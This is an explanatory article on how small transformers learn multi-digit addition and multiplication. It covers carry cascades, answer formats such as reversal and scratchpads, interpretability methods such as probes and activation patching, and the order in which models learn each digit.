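# How Small Transformers Learn, or Fail to Learn, Multi-Digit Addition and Multiplication

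## Columns, carries and the parts of a small transformer

A transformer is a kind of neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. The large language models behind chatbots are transformers, and so are much smaller networks that researchers train from random starting weights on one narrow task. Multi-digit arithmetic has been a favourite task since 2021. Researchers train a small network on many examples such as 445+555=1000, check whether it can complete new ones, and then study its internal computations to find out what procedure it follows, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Small transformers can learn to add almost perfectly, but multiplication is harder. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained one in the ordinary way on products of two four-digit numbers, and it got fewer than 1% of them right.

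Arithmetic is a useful task for studying transformers because anyone can compute the right answer to any problem, and schoolbooks give at least one procedure that always produces it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) point out in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that for most tasks nobody knows what the correct internal procedure would be, so a proposed explanation of a network may be genuine or merely plausible. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) adds that in multiplication, a wrong digit in a known place helps narrow down which step went wrong.

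These networks also have little room to memorize answers. Five-digit addition has ten billion possible questions (100,000 × 100,000), while the models of Quirke and colleagues have roughly ten million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. An earlier network, described in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023), was trained on about 1.8 million questions, less than 0.02% of the total, and still did well on questions it had never seen. A stored table of whole questions cannot explain that, but a smaller table might, since there are only a hundred pairs of digits and a network could store a result for each. The argument is also weaker for short numbers, because three-digit addition has only a million questions, fewer than such a network has parameters. Even when a correct procedure is known, the network may have learned a different one, or one that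 works on nearly every question but fails on the rest.

### Three kinds of column

Call each decimal place of a calculation a column, and count the columns from 0 at the units. The carry-in is the amount that a column receives from the one below it. On paper, 445 + 555 goes like this:

| Column | Digits | Sum of digits | Carry-in | Total | Answer digit | Carry passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
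| 0 (units) | 5 + 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (tens) | 4 + 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 4 + 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (thousands) | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three lower columns produce a carry, but for different reasons. The units digits sum to 10 or more, and any such column produces a carry whether or not it receives one. The tens and hundreds columns are sum-to-nine columns, meaning that the digits in each sum to exactly 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less, which this example lacks, never produces a carry, because even a carry-in of 1 brings its total to at most 9. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more, 10 sum to 9, and 45 sum to 8 or less.

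In addition the carry is always 0 or 1, because the largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. (In multiplication a column adds up several products of digits, and its carry can be much larger.)

Changing one digit of a sum can change every digit of the answer. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1000. This is a carry cascade, in which a carry travels left through one or more columns whose digits sum to nine. The carry into any column depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't sum to nine. If those digits sum to ten or more, there is a carry. If they sum to less than nine, or if no such column exists, there is none. In most random sums the search for this column is short. In the worst case it runs all the way to the units, and the highest digit of the answer then depends on the lowest digits of the question.

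People avoid searching for carries by starting at the units and taking each carry as it comes. A transformer that writes its answer in the usual order can't do this, because it writes the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. For 445+555=, it has to account for the carries from all three columns before it writes anything. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared this plain format, 128+367=495, with a reversed format that writes the units first, so the answer reads 594. In the reversed format, each new digit depends only on the two digits in its column and one carry.

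### From digits to a prediction

A small addition model receives 445+555= as eight tokens, one for each character. A token is the unit of text that the network processes, and the whole vocabulary may be only the ten digits and a few signs. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In the model of Lee and colleagues, the list has 384 entries. The digit 4 has the same embedding wherever it appears, but a 4 in the hundreds and a 4 in the tens have different values, so the model also needs information about position. A common solution is to add to each embedding a second list of numbers specific to the token's position in the sequence.

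The result is one vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as traffic on a shared channel, the residual stream. Each part of the network takes its input from the vector at a position and adds its output back in. Nothing vanishes unless a later part cancels it. One layer of the network therefore does this:

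state after the layer = state before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads move information between positions, and no other part of the network does. At each position a head computes a query vector, and at every position a key vector and a value vector. The better the query at position *t* matches the key at position *s*, the more weight the head gives to *s*:

weight(*t*, *s*) = exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ / √*d*) / Σᵤ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵤ / √*d*)

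Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over the positions the head can attend to, which in a text-generating model are the current one and those before it. The weights add up to 1. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors, applies a linear map to the result, and adds it to the stream at *t*. For 445+555=, a head at the equals sign might put half its weight on the tens digit of the first number and half on the tens digit of the second, which would bring information about both digits of column 1 to that position.

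The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then adds the digits. It applies the same function to each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, passing the result through a nonlinear step such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplying by a second matrix. The nonlinear step matters because carrying depends on thresholds. When a column's total goes from 9 to 10, the answer digit drops from 9 to 0 and a carry appears, and no fixed weighted sum of the inputs can produce that jump.

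Layers run in sequence, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes an unusually clear division of work between layers in a four-layer model of two-digit addition with one attention head per layer. In the first layer, each answer digit attends to the matching digits of the question, and the second layer computes the carry where there is one. However, the researchers penalised unnecessary attention during training, and ordinary training may not divide the work as clearly.

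After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the current position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At the equals sign, these are the probabilities for the first answer digit. The network appends the selected digit to its input, runs again, and predicts the second answer digit from the position of the first. All the information needed to predict a digit therefore has to reach the position just before it.

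In the one-layer model of Quirke and Barez, a five-digit question and its six-digit answer take up 18 positions, but the useful work happens at only six of them, starting at the equals sign. The model completes each answer digit one position before the digit appears. This is partly forced by the single layer, because whatever it computes at one position goes straight into the prediction there and no later head can use it. The model therefore has to start afresh for every digit. A second layer removes this restriction because its heads can read results that the first layer left at earlier positions, which helps considerably with a long cascade of carries.

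### Loss and accuracy

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a single answer digit, this is usually cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct digit. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of about 2.3. At *p* = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at *p* = 0.99 it is 0.01. The loss for the whole answer is the mean over its digits, but researchers often plot each digit separately because a model may learn one column long before another. During training, the model is given the correct earlier digits when it predicts each digit, so an error in an early digit does not raise the loss on later ones.

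Accuracy can mean exact match, the share of answers with every digit right, or digit accuracy, the share of individual digits that are right. Suppose a model handles one carry but not a cascade, and answers 445+555= with 0900. Two of the four digits are correct, so digit accuracy is 50% and exact match is zero. Digit errors are not independent, since one lost carry can make several digits wrong at once. If they were, 99% digit accuracy would mean about 94% exact match on six-digit answers. Both measures are averages over the questions the tester drew, so a model can fail on every long cascade and still score very well on random sums.

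### Looking inside

Two of the standard tools only let us observe a network. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the internal states that the network produces for many questions and finds the few directions along which they vary most. We can then plot the states along these directions and colour each point by the kind of column in the question. If the points fall into three clusters, that is a good hint that the network distinguishes the three kinds, but only a hint, because the plot does not show that later parts of the network use the distinction. PCA can also miss things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the directions of greatest variance need not carry the information of interest, and that PCA forces its directions to be at right angles when the real ones may overlap.

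A linear probe is a linear function fitted to a network's internal states to predict a chosen quantity, such as the carry into the hundreds column. Bai and colleagues used linear probes to look for running column totals in a multiplication model. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be read linearly from the state, but not that the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses. In arithmetic, a probe can predict a carry that the network never computed. If both digits of a column are linearly readable, so is their sum, and the probe only has to separate sums of 9 or less from sums of 10 or more. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be encoded nonlinearly, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions.

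To learn what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they replace one part's output with zeros or with its average over many questions, and record which answers go wrong. If only questions with a carry into the hundreds fail, the part is probably involved in that carry. But if two heads deliver the same carry, removing either one may change nothing, so both look useless. Quirke and colleagues had this problem when they used ablation to map a network that both adds and subtracts. Their map missed about ten parts that mattered for subtraction, because the network could do without any one of them. Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is, because it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

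Activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from another input, is more precise than deleting the state. For example, a researcher can run the model on 444+555= and save its states, then run it on 445+555= and overwrite one state with the saved version. If the first answer digit flips from 1 to 0, that state carried information about the cascade. A careful researcher would repeat the swap with a state saved from 446+555=, which has the same carries as 445+555= but a different units digit. The first digit should then stay at 1.

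Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap determines what the test shows. If putting a state from the correct run into an altered run restores the right answer, the state was sufficient. If putting a state from the altered run into the correct run loses the right answer, the original state was necessary. The two tests can disagree. When an answer digit needs both a column sum and a carry, and the altered run has both wrong, restoring only the carry does not correct the digit, even though the carry matters. When two heads supply the same carry, corrupting one of them leaves the answer correct.

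Patching also gives no information about inputs outside the tested set or about features that the two inputs share. Measuring accuracy can hide a part's effect, because accuracy changes only when that part changes the answer from right to wrong. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which shows partial effects.

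Researchers use these tests to establish a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. The ideal circuit is small, necessary and sufficient. Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely meet all three criteria, and that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

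## Reversed answers, padding and written working: how format changes what is learned

The earliest experiments on arithmetic in transformers changed only the training text. The same sum can be written as 48+357=405, with the answer reversed, with leading zeros, or with the working shown. Between 2021 and 2023, four research groups found that the choice of format can determine whether a model learns to add at all. A format can make it easier for the model to find digits in the same column and can reduce the calculation needed to predict each digit.

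### Finding the column

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5, a 220-million-parameter language model pretrained on ordinary text, on only 1,000 sums. T5's usual tokens can hold one digit or several, so 132 might become 1 and 32, while 232 becomes 23 and 2. With these tokens, the model barely learned two-digit sums and got nothing right from five digits up. Putting a space between digits (8 3 2) forces one token per digit. This worked much better, but accuracy still fell to zero at 15 digits. When each digit was followed by its power of ten (8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0), accuracy stayed close to 100% up to 15 digits.

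Without place-value labels, a model has to count the digits to the right of the 8 in 832 to determine that it stands for hundreds, and counting gets harder as numbers get longer. A simpler remedy is to pad numbers with zeros to the same length, so that each place value is always in the same position. Above 12 digits, zero-padding was more accurate than only putting spaces between digits, but its accuracy was only about 20% at 15 digits.

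These differences largely disappear with enough data. After 10 million examples of sums with up to 30 digits, almost every way of writing the numbers gave over 99.9% accuracy, and even T5's usual tokens gave 97.9%. Earlier training on text also matters. With 1,000 examples and labelled digits, the pretrained model got 99.3% of 15-digit sums right, while a model that started from random weights got none right. The pretrained model also reached 97.6% in base 19. Base-19 sums are very unlikely to have appeared in the ordinary text it was trained on, so it was not just recalling sums it had memorized.

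A model trained on sums with digits in fixed positions can fail when the digits appear elsewhere. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, using a 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch. They mixed 120,000 ordinary sums with dialogues in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers. Few of the dialogues contained four- or five-digit sums, so the model had to learn those mainly from the bare sums. It got 98% of bare five-digit sums right, but only 12% of those in dialogues. When Shen and colleagues replaced the plus and equals signs with a random number of spaces, accuracy in the dialogues rose to 82%. The first model had apparently learned to look for each digit at a particular place in the text, so it usually failed when a dialogue moved the digits.

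### One sum in four formats

In 48 + 357 = 405, the units produce a carry, and the tens column sums to nine, so it passes the carry on. The table lists the information each prediction needs. In the scratchpad, A is an answer digit and C is the carry.

| Format | Training text | What each prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48+357=405 | 4: every digit of both numbers. 0: the tens and units digits. 5: the units digits. |
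| Zero-padded | 048+357=0405 | The first 0 and the 4: every digit of both numbers. The second 0: the tens and units digits. 5: the units digits. |
| Reversed | 48+357=504 | 5: the units digits. 0: the tens digits and the carry from the units. 4: the hundreds digit and the carry from the tens. |
| Scratchpad | 48+357: A→5, C→1; A→0, C→1; A→4, C→0; 405 | Each step: the digits of one column and the carry in the previous step. Final answer: digits copied from the steps. |

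Padding leaves the amount of calculation as it was and only makes the columns easier to find. Reversal reduces the calculation, although the carry does not appear anywhere in the text. The model can recover it from the column it has just finished. If that column has digits *a* and *b* and the written answer digit is *s*, then

carry = 1 if *a* + *b* > *s*, and 0 otherwise.

This works because a column that produces a carry loses ten from its total, so its written digit is smaller than *a* + *b*. If it produces no carry, the written digit is at least *a* + *b*. In the example, 8 + 7 is greater than the written 5, so the tens receive a carry, and 4 + 5 is greater than the written 0, so the hundreds do too.

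The rule works even for a column whose digits sum to nine, such as the tens, where a written 9 means no carry and a written 0 means a carry. The model therefore never has to look back more than one column, however many columns the carry cascades through.

### What reversal gained

Lee and colleagues tested this on sums of numbers with up to three digits, using a model with 10.6 million parameters and random starting weights. Their main training set had 10,000 examples: all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with equal numbers of examples with zero, one, two and three carries. On random test sums, the model reached about 88% accuracy with the plain format. With the reversed format, its accuracy climbed steeply between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples and ended at practically 100%.

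The comparison is not quite fair, because only the reversed examples had a dollar sign at each end. Adding dollar signs to the plain format raised its accuracy to 97.8%, and zero-padding raised it to 97.7%. Most of the gap in final accuracy therefore came from something other than digit order, perhaps clearer marking of where each sum begins. When both formats had dollar signs, reversal still had an advantage, mainly in needing fewer examples.

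The reversed format's advantage also grew with length. As sums lengthened to ten digits, the plain format needed more and more examples, while the reversed format needed roughly the same number. This fits the table above, since a longer number adds columns to the reversed calculation without making any column harder.

Lee and colleagues also tested how much the trained models depend on digits they have already written. They replaced the first two answer digits of a three-digit sum with random wrong ones and recorded the next prediction. The reversed model got that digit right 81% of the time and was never off by more than 1. A model that adds the column's two digits correctly but sometimes gets the carry wrong would produce this pattern. If the model recovered the carry only by comparing *a* + *b* with the written digit, it would be wrong in about 30% of these tests instead of 19%, so it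 probably takes the carry partly from the question.

The plain model got the units digit exactly right only 50% of the time and was often off by more than 1. That digit depends only on the two units digits of the question, but the model had learned to rely on the higher digits of its own answer.

### Addition as a table with missing entries

Why does accuracy rise so suddenly once there are enough examples? Lee and colleagues compare learning addition to a mathematical problem called matrix completion, which is to fill in the missing entries of a table from a few known ones. For two-digit addition, the table *M* has 100 rows and 100 columns, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is *i* + *j*. If *N* is the column of all the numbers and **1** is a column of ones, then

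*M* = *N***1**ᵀ + **1***N*ᵀ

Every row of the addition table is a combination of two fixed rows, the list of all the numbers and a row of ones, so the table has rank 2. The training examples are its known entries, and learning to add means filling in the others.

A table this regular needs few known entries. If three corners of a rectangle are known, the fourth follows:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = *M*(*i*, *l*) + *M*(*k*, *j*) − *M*(*k*, *l*)

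Each new entry may complete further rectangles. With too few known entries, the process soon stalls, but once they connect all the rows and columns, the process can fill the whole table. The chance of success jumps from almost zero to almost one over a narrow range of known entries. In the experiment, the jump came at around 1,500 known entries out of 10,000, and the transformer learned two-digit addition at about the same point.

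The paper's appendix gives a different rule for filling in entries, which sets the determinant of each two-by-two block to zero. This is correct for a table of rank 1 but wrong for addition. If the known entries are 2, 3 and 3, the rule fills in 4.5 instead of 4. The error doesn't necessarily change the threshold, which depends on which entries the process can reach, not on their values.

The network's success with numbers it never saw in training is a better reason to doubt that it does anything like matrix completion. If a number never occurs in training, its row in the table is empty, and no completion method can fill it. Lee and colleagues withheld 500 numbers, about half of those up to 999, and the reversed model still got 100% on sums that used them. In the table, 347 is only the name of a row, but the network receives the digits 3, 4 and 7, which it has seen in other numbers.

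Lee and colleagues then made the test harder by withholding the digit 5 from the units place during training. Accuracy on sums with a 5 there dropped to 66%, which is poor but far better than guessing. So the model had applied some of what it learned about 5 in other columns, which matrix completion cannot do. They conclude that the network's mechanism is fundamentally different.

The comparison also fails for longer numbers. Each additional digit makes the table ten times as wide and ten times as high, so the number of entries needed should grow at least tenfold, but the reversed format needed roughly the same number of examples for ten digits as for five. Rank also cannot explain why some operations are harder than others, because a multiplication table has rank 1 and should be easier to complete than an addition table. The comparison is still a plausible account of why the curve is steep,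 but only in the smallest case.

### Written working and its price

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) let the model write its intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes that the units give 6 and carry 1, then that the tens give 8 and carry 0, and finally 86. They trained language models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Models above a certain size solved the task with a scratchpad, but even the largest failed without one.

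A transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform when it answers directly. Each token it writes gives it another pass through those layers, and it can look up written carries later. Nye and colleagues tested whether scratchpads helped only by adding information during training. They took models that had learned with a scratchpad and trained them to answer directly. They saw no significant benefit, which suggests that the models needed to write the steps when answering.

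Those models had all learned from ordinary text first, but Lee and colleagues showed that scratchpads also help a small model with no such training. Their simplified scratchpad gives only the answer digit and the carry for each column, as in the table above. Their detailed scratchpad also repeats the digits still to be added, the answer so far and the sum for the current column.

| Format | Examples needed for 100% | Tokens per example | Tokens in total |
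|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | not reached with 10,000 | 13 | none |
| Reversed | 2,500 to over 4,000 | 15 | 37,500 to over 60,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

The figure for reversal is a range because the paper gives around 2,500 in one place and more than 4,000 in another. Either way, the detailed scratchpad needs the fewest examples and the most text. Even after training, the model has to write 258 tokens for each answer, compared with 6 in the reversed format. The detailed scratchpad is a good choice when examples are scarce and computation is plentiful. For addition, reversal is better because a computer can generate as many examples as needed.

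A model may write correct steps without using them. When Lee and colleagues replaced the digits or carries in the simplified scratchpad with random ones, the model needed more examples to learn addition, but with enough of them it still reached full accuracy.

Scratchpads can also fail because the model loses track of which digits it has added. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on additions of up to ten digits with the working written out, then tested it on 11-digit numbers. It got none right, usually because it skipped a column. When the working repeated all the remaining digits before each step, the model got 96% of 12-digit additions right. The repetition did not help a model trained from scratch.

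### How small a step has to be

Breaking a calculation into steps helps only if the model can learn each step. Lee and colleagues compared two scratchpads for subtraction. One used the method most people would, which is to decide which number is larger, swap the two if necessary, and then subtract column by column. The other subtracted column by column straight away and corrected a negative result at the end, and it worked considerably better. Most errors with the first method came from the initial comparison, while the column steps were usually correct.

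The same thing seems to have happened in multiplication in Kasliwal (2026), *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*. Its main models have about 10.6 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained first on Wikipedia text, then on written calculations in four stages: addition and subtraction, the single-digit times table, longer multiplication, and long division. The multiplication scratchpad splits each number into hundreds, tens and units, then multiplies each part of one number by each part of the other. For 983 × 43, one model wrote all six products correctly (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9) but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269.

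The format can require the model to add as many as nine such terms in one step. At this point in training, the model correctly answered 93% of two-number sums within its trained range but only 11% of multiplications. Kasliwal concludes that the final sum is too large a step for a six-layer network and proposes adding the terms two at a time, but did not test this.

Results on division offer some support. An earlier scratchpad, which required the model to estimate large parts of the quotient, led to 1 correct answer out of 25. A new one, which finds one digit of the quotient at a time as in school long division, led to 14 out of 25. On a separate, larger test with single-digit divisors, the new scratchpad reached 86.7%. But the two versions also used different training stages, so the new scratchpad may not explain all of the improvement.

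Step size is a plausible explanation, but other features of the experiment could have made the final sum hard. The model had to write the total with its highest digit first, which brings back the difficulty that reversal was meant to remove. It also used standard text tokens, which split longer numbers irregularly and with which Nogueira and colleagues got very poor results. Each setup also ran only once.

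The order and packing of the data also mattered. After the division stage, training went back to the start of the data, which covered addition and subtraction, and accuracy on single-digit divisors fell from 86.7% to zero. In an earlier test, Kasliwal gave each problem its own block of 256 tokens and filled the rest with blanks (a different kind of padding from putting zeros in front of a number). Overall accuracy dropped from 40% to 1%, because most of each block contained nothing for the model to learn from. The models also needed the Wikipedia stage to learn arithmetic at all, while those of Lee and colleagues did not. This may be because the arithmetic training in that comparison was short, at 5,000 steps with four sequences each.

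### When reversal does not help

Nogueira and colleagues had already tried writing the answer backwards in 2021. They expected this to make addition easier, but both orders reached nearly 100% accuracy on sums of up to 60 digits. Their models had millions of examples and a label on every digit, so reversal could improve little. The usual order did better on numbers longer than those in training.

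Previous training can also make reversal harmful. Lee and colleagues trained the largest of three versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, on 1,000 more examples. Reversal raised its accuracy on addition from 34% to 81% but lowered its accuracy on subtraction from 85% to 66%. They suspect that the model had to unlearn the usual order, although that doesn't explain why addition improved.

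In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found a more surprising exception in a small model trained from scratch. They used almost the same network as Lee and colleagues but trained it to add four numbers of up to three digits, and it converged faster with the plain format than with the reversed one.

One likely reason is that each column is harder with four numbers. With two numbers, there are 100 digit pairs and two possible carry-ins, which makes 200 cases per column. With four numbers, there are 10,000 digit combinations and the carry-in can be anything from 0 to 3, which makes 40,000 cases. The model can still recover the carry from the written digit, but a single comparison is no longer enough because it has to work out how many tens the column contained. With reversed answers, each digit still depends on one column and a carry, but this function is no longer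 simple to learn.

The training data differed too. Zhao and colleagues used a million sums with uniformly random numbers, while Lee and colleagues used a few thousand and balanced the number of carries. Lee and colleagues also mostly measured how many examples a model needs, while Zhao and colleagues tracked its errors during training on a large fixed set. A format that reduces the number of examples needed does not necessarily reduce the number of training steps, especially when examples are plentiful. Zhao and colleagues also put exactly one sum in each training sequence, so their plain format may not have had the unclear boundaries that the dollar signs seem to have fixed.

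## Learning curves of single digits and the appearance of sudden ability

A model's overall accuracy does not show which columns it has learned, so *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) plots a separate loss curve for each answer digit. The model was a one-layer transformer that added two five-digit numbers and wrote six-digit answers in the plain format. Each curve stayed high for a while, then fell steeply and levelled off, and the drops came at different times. A model trained on 15-digit addition had 16 such drops.

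Nanda and Lieberum call each drop a phase change. Their post is mainly about grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, begins to answer new questions correctly. They produced grokking in five-digit addition only by training repeatedly on about 700 examples with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. When they gave the model new sums throughout training, its training loss was also its loss on unseen sums, so grokking could not occur. The steep drops still appeared, so they do not depend on the model memorizing examples first.

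### How separate drops blend into one curve

The total loss is a mean over digits, so it falls by only 0.38 when the loss on one of six digits drops from 2.3 (pure guessing) to almost zero. With 16 digits, it falls by 0.14. Drops that come close together also overlap, which makes the total curve look smoother than the curves for single digits. The total curve for five-digit addition still had visible bumps because it combined only six drops.

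Nanda and Lieberum speculate that the smooth loss curves of large language models are sums of many small phase changes. They may be right, but a smooth total is not evidence for this, because it would also result if every part improved gradually. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a separate curve for each part, and nobody has a complete list of the parts for large models.

The post tentatively suggests that a single digit improves so steeply because a circuit has several parts that are useful only together. To add a column, attention has to bring both digits to the right position and the MLP has to combine them. While one part is still bad, improving the other hardly lowers the loss, so both parts receive only weak gradients.

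In a toy model of this effect, the two parts have strengths *u* and *v*, and the loss is ½(1 − *uv*)². Gradient descent then changes *u* at the rate *v*(1 − *uv*) and *v* at the rate *u*(1 − *uv*), so each part grows slowly while the other is small. If the two start equal, the product *uv* follows an S-shaped curve. It takes about as long to grow from 0.0001 to 0.01, which barely changes the loss, as from 0.01 to 0.5, which cuts the loss by about three quarters.

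### Adding before carrying

Quirke and Barez split the learning curve of each answer digit in their one-layer model by what the training question requires. In the first group of questions, the model only has to add the two digits in the column. In the second, it also has to use a carry from the column to the right. In the third, that carry comes through a column whose digits sum to nine.

For the tens, hundreds and thousands digits, the first two groups of questions started with the same high loss. The loss then fell quickly in both groups, though faster for questions that needed only adding, and after that it fell slowly in both. Quirke and Barez suggest that the three stages are memorization, discovery of an algorithm and cleanup, although loss curves alone cannot show what the network is doing in each stage.

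This lag is to be expected. If the model can compute the last digit of a column's sum but not the carry-in, two answers remain about equally likely, and the loss is about 0.69 instead of 2.3. If it can compute the carry-in but not the sum, all ten digits are still equally likely and the loss stays at 2.3. Computing the carry-in therefore lowers the loss only once the model can add the column's digits, and then by about 0.69.

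The third group stayed noisy throughout. The model learned short cases such as 45 + 55 = 100, but its loss remained high on cascades such as 445 + 555 = 1000. Quirke and Barez attribute the noise to the model's inability to do cascades reliably, since its circuit covers only a few columns. The rarity of long cascades probably adds to the noise. A given column sums to nine in 10% of random sums, and two neighbouring columns both do so in only 1%, so each training batch contains few long cascades and their average loss fluctuates. Rarity also limits how much the model can reduce its overall loss by learning these cases. Quirke and Barez estimate that learning to add the digits removes about half of the loss, while learning to handle sum-to-nine columns removes about 5%.

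### Which digit comes first

Nanda and Lieberum found that their model usually learned the two highest digits of the answer first, although the order varied between runs. This surprised them because the units digit never needs a carry and so seems the easiest. Quirke and Barez also found that the highest digit was learned fastest. Once the units digit started to improve, it soon had the lowest loss of any digit.

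In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) plotted learning curves for single digits in a different kind of model, an encoder, which processes the whole question in both directions and predicts all answer digits at once. The model learned the first and last digits before the middle ones. The order in which it learned the middle digits depended on how positions were encoded. With absolute positions, which label each place in the sequence, it learned them separately. With relative positions, which encode only the distance between two tokens, it learned them together, perhaps because it could use one procedure for every column.

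The most detailed curves come from Zhao and colleagues, who recorded the error of each digit in their four-number addition experiment and in a simple kind of multiplication.

| Study | Task | Format | Model | Order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and Lieberum | Two 5-digit numbers added | Plain | One layer | Varies between runs; the two highest digits usually first |
| Quirke and Barez | Two 5-digit numbers added | Plain | One layer | Highest digit fastest; units soon reach the lowest loss |
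| Jelassi and colleagues | Two numbers of up to 5 digits added | Highest digit on the left, all predicted at once | Six-layer encoder | First and last digits, then the middle |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two or four numbers of up to 3 digits added | Plain and reversed | Six layers, 10.6 million parameters | Highest to lowest in both formats |
| Zhao and colleagues | Number of up to 40 digits times one digit | Plain and reversed | Six layers, 10.6 million parameters | From both ends at once |

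In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained models on four- or five-digit sums with reversed answers and tested them on sums with up to nine digits. Accuracy approached 100% in the low positions and stayed near zero in the highest ones. The highest positions occur only in numbers longer than those in training, so the curves show a failure on longer numbers, even though they resemble learning from the units upwards.

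In all the addition studies in the table, models learned the highest digit early, partly because it is easier. In a sum of two numbers, the highest digit is 0 or 1, so a guess is right about half the time. In a sum of four random numbers below 1,000, the thousands digit is 1 or 2 in about 92% of cases, and the hundreds digits of the four numbers alone predict it about 94% of the time. Every lower digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and a single wrong carry makes it wrong.

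The results conflict mainly over the units digit, which Jelassi and colleagues' encoders learn early and Zhao and colleagues' models learn last. Adding four numbers makes the units harder, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues found the same order with two numbers. Attention in both directions may also matter. When Zhao and colleagues let their model attend both ways over the text available so far, the high digits still improved first, but the units later overtook the tens.

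Jelassi and colleagues' format may also make the last digit look easier to learn than it is. They put blanks after short numbers, so 51 becomes 5, 1, blank. The last position of the answer is then often a blank, which should be easier to predict than a units digit.

### Highest digit first, even when it is written last

In the plain format, Zhao and colleagues' model for adding four numbers learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens (after about 25,000 training steps) and the units (after about 40,000). With reversed answers, the model had to write the units digit first, but it still learned the thousands digit first and the units last, with sharper drops in between.

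Zhao and colleagues found that the model learned the higher digits first in many variations of the experiment. They wrote the answer digits in two scrambled orders, reversed the digits of the input numbers, changed the random seed and enlarged the network to 20 and 100 million parameters. They also fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model already trained on ordinary text. The order was the same each time. Two other ways of encoding positions made the units digit even harder to learn. With these encodings and reversed answers, the model had not learned it after more than two million steps.

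A scratchpad changed the order in which the model learned the digits more than any of this did. In one version, the model first grouped the digits by column and then wrote the answer. For 215 + 347 + 108 + 624, the grouping is 100(2+3+1+6) + 10(1+4+0+2) + 1(5+7+8+4). The model learned in about 10,000 training steps instead of 60,000, still from the highest digit down. In the other version, it also wrote the column totals, 100(12) + 10(7) + 1(24). This took only about 1,000 steps, and after the thousands digit the model learned the other three almost together. The long delays between digits therefore seem to come from having to work out the column totals internally.

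Zhao and colleagues also compared whole answers with the correct ones, and describe the model as an approximation that gets steadily more precise. They needed a scale of ±800 to plot its errors after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, but only ±20 after 60,000 steps. The errors at each stage roughly followed a bell curve. This pattern partly reflects the order in which the model learns the digits. If the thousands and hundreds are right and the last two digits are random, the answer can be off by at most 99, and small errors are more common than large ones. The pattern does not show that the model computes a rough total first and then refines it.

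Multiplying a long number by a single digit gave a different pattern. The units digit came early, while learning also spread down from the highest digit, so that the digits in between came last. The same happened in both formats, in two scrambled orders and with 50-digit numbers. (In products of two long numbers, which have many more partial products per column, the order is a separate question.)

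It makes sense that the model learns the units digit of a product early, because that digit depends only on the units digits of the two factors, and each of these gives some information by itself. In 345901 × 8 = 2767208, the factor 8 alone shows that the answer is even. If either factor ends in 0, so does the product. In addition, knowing the units digit of only one number doesn't narrow down the units digit of the sum.

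### What one digit gives away

Zhao and colleagues made this idea precise with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is in bits. It is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent. The conditional version, *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), measures how much information *X* adds about *Y* when *Z* is already known.

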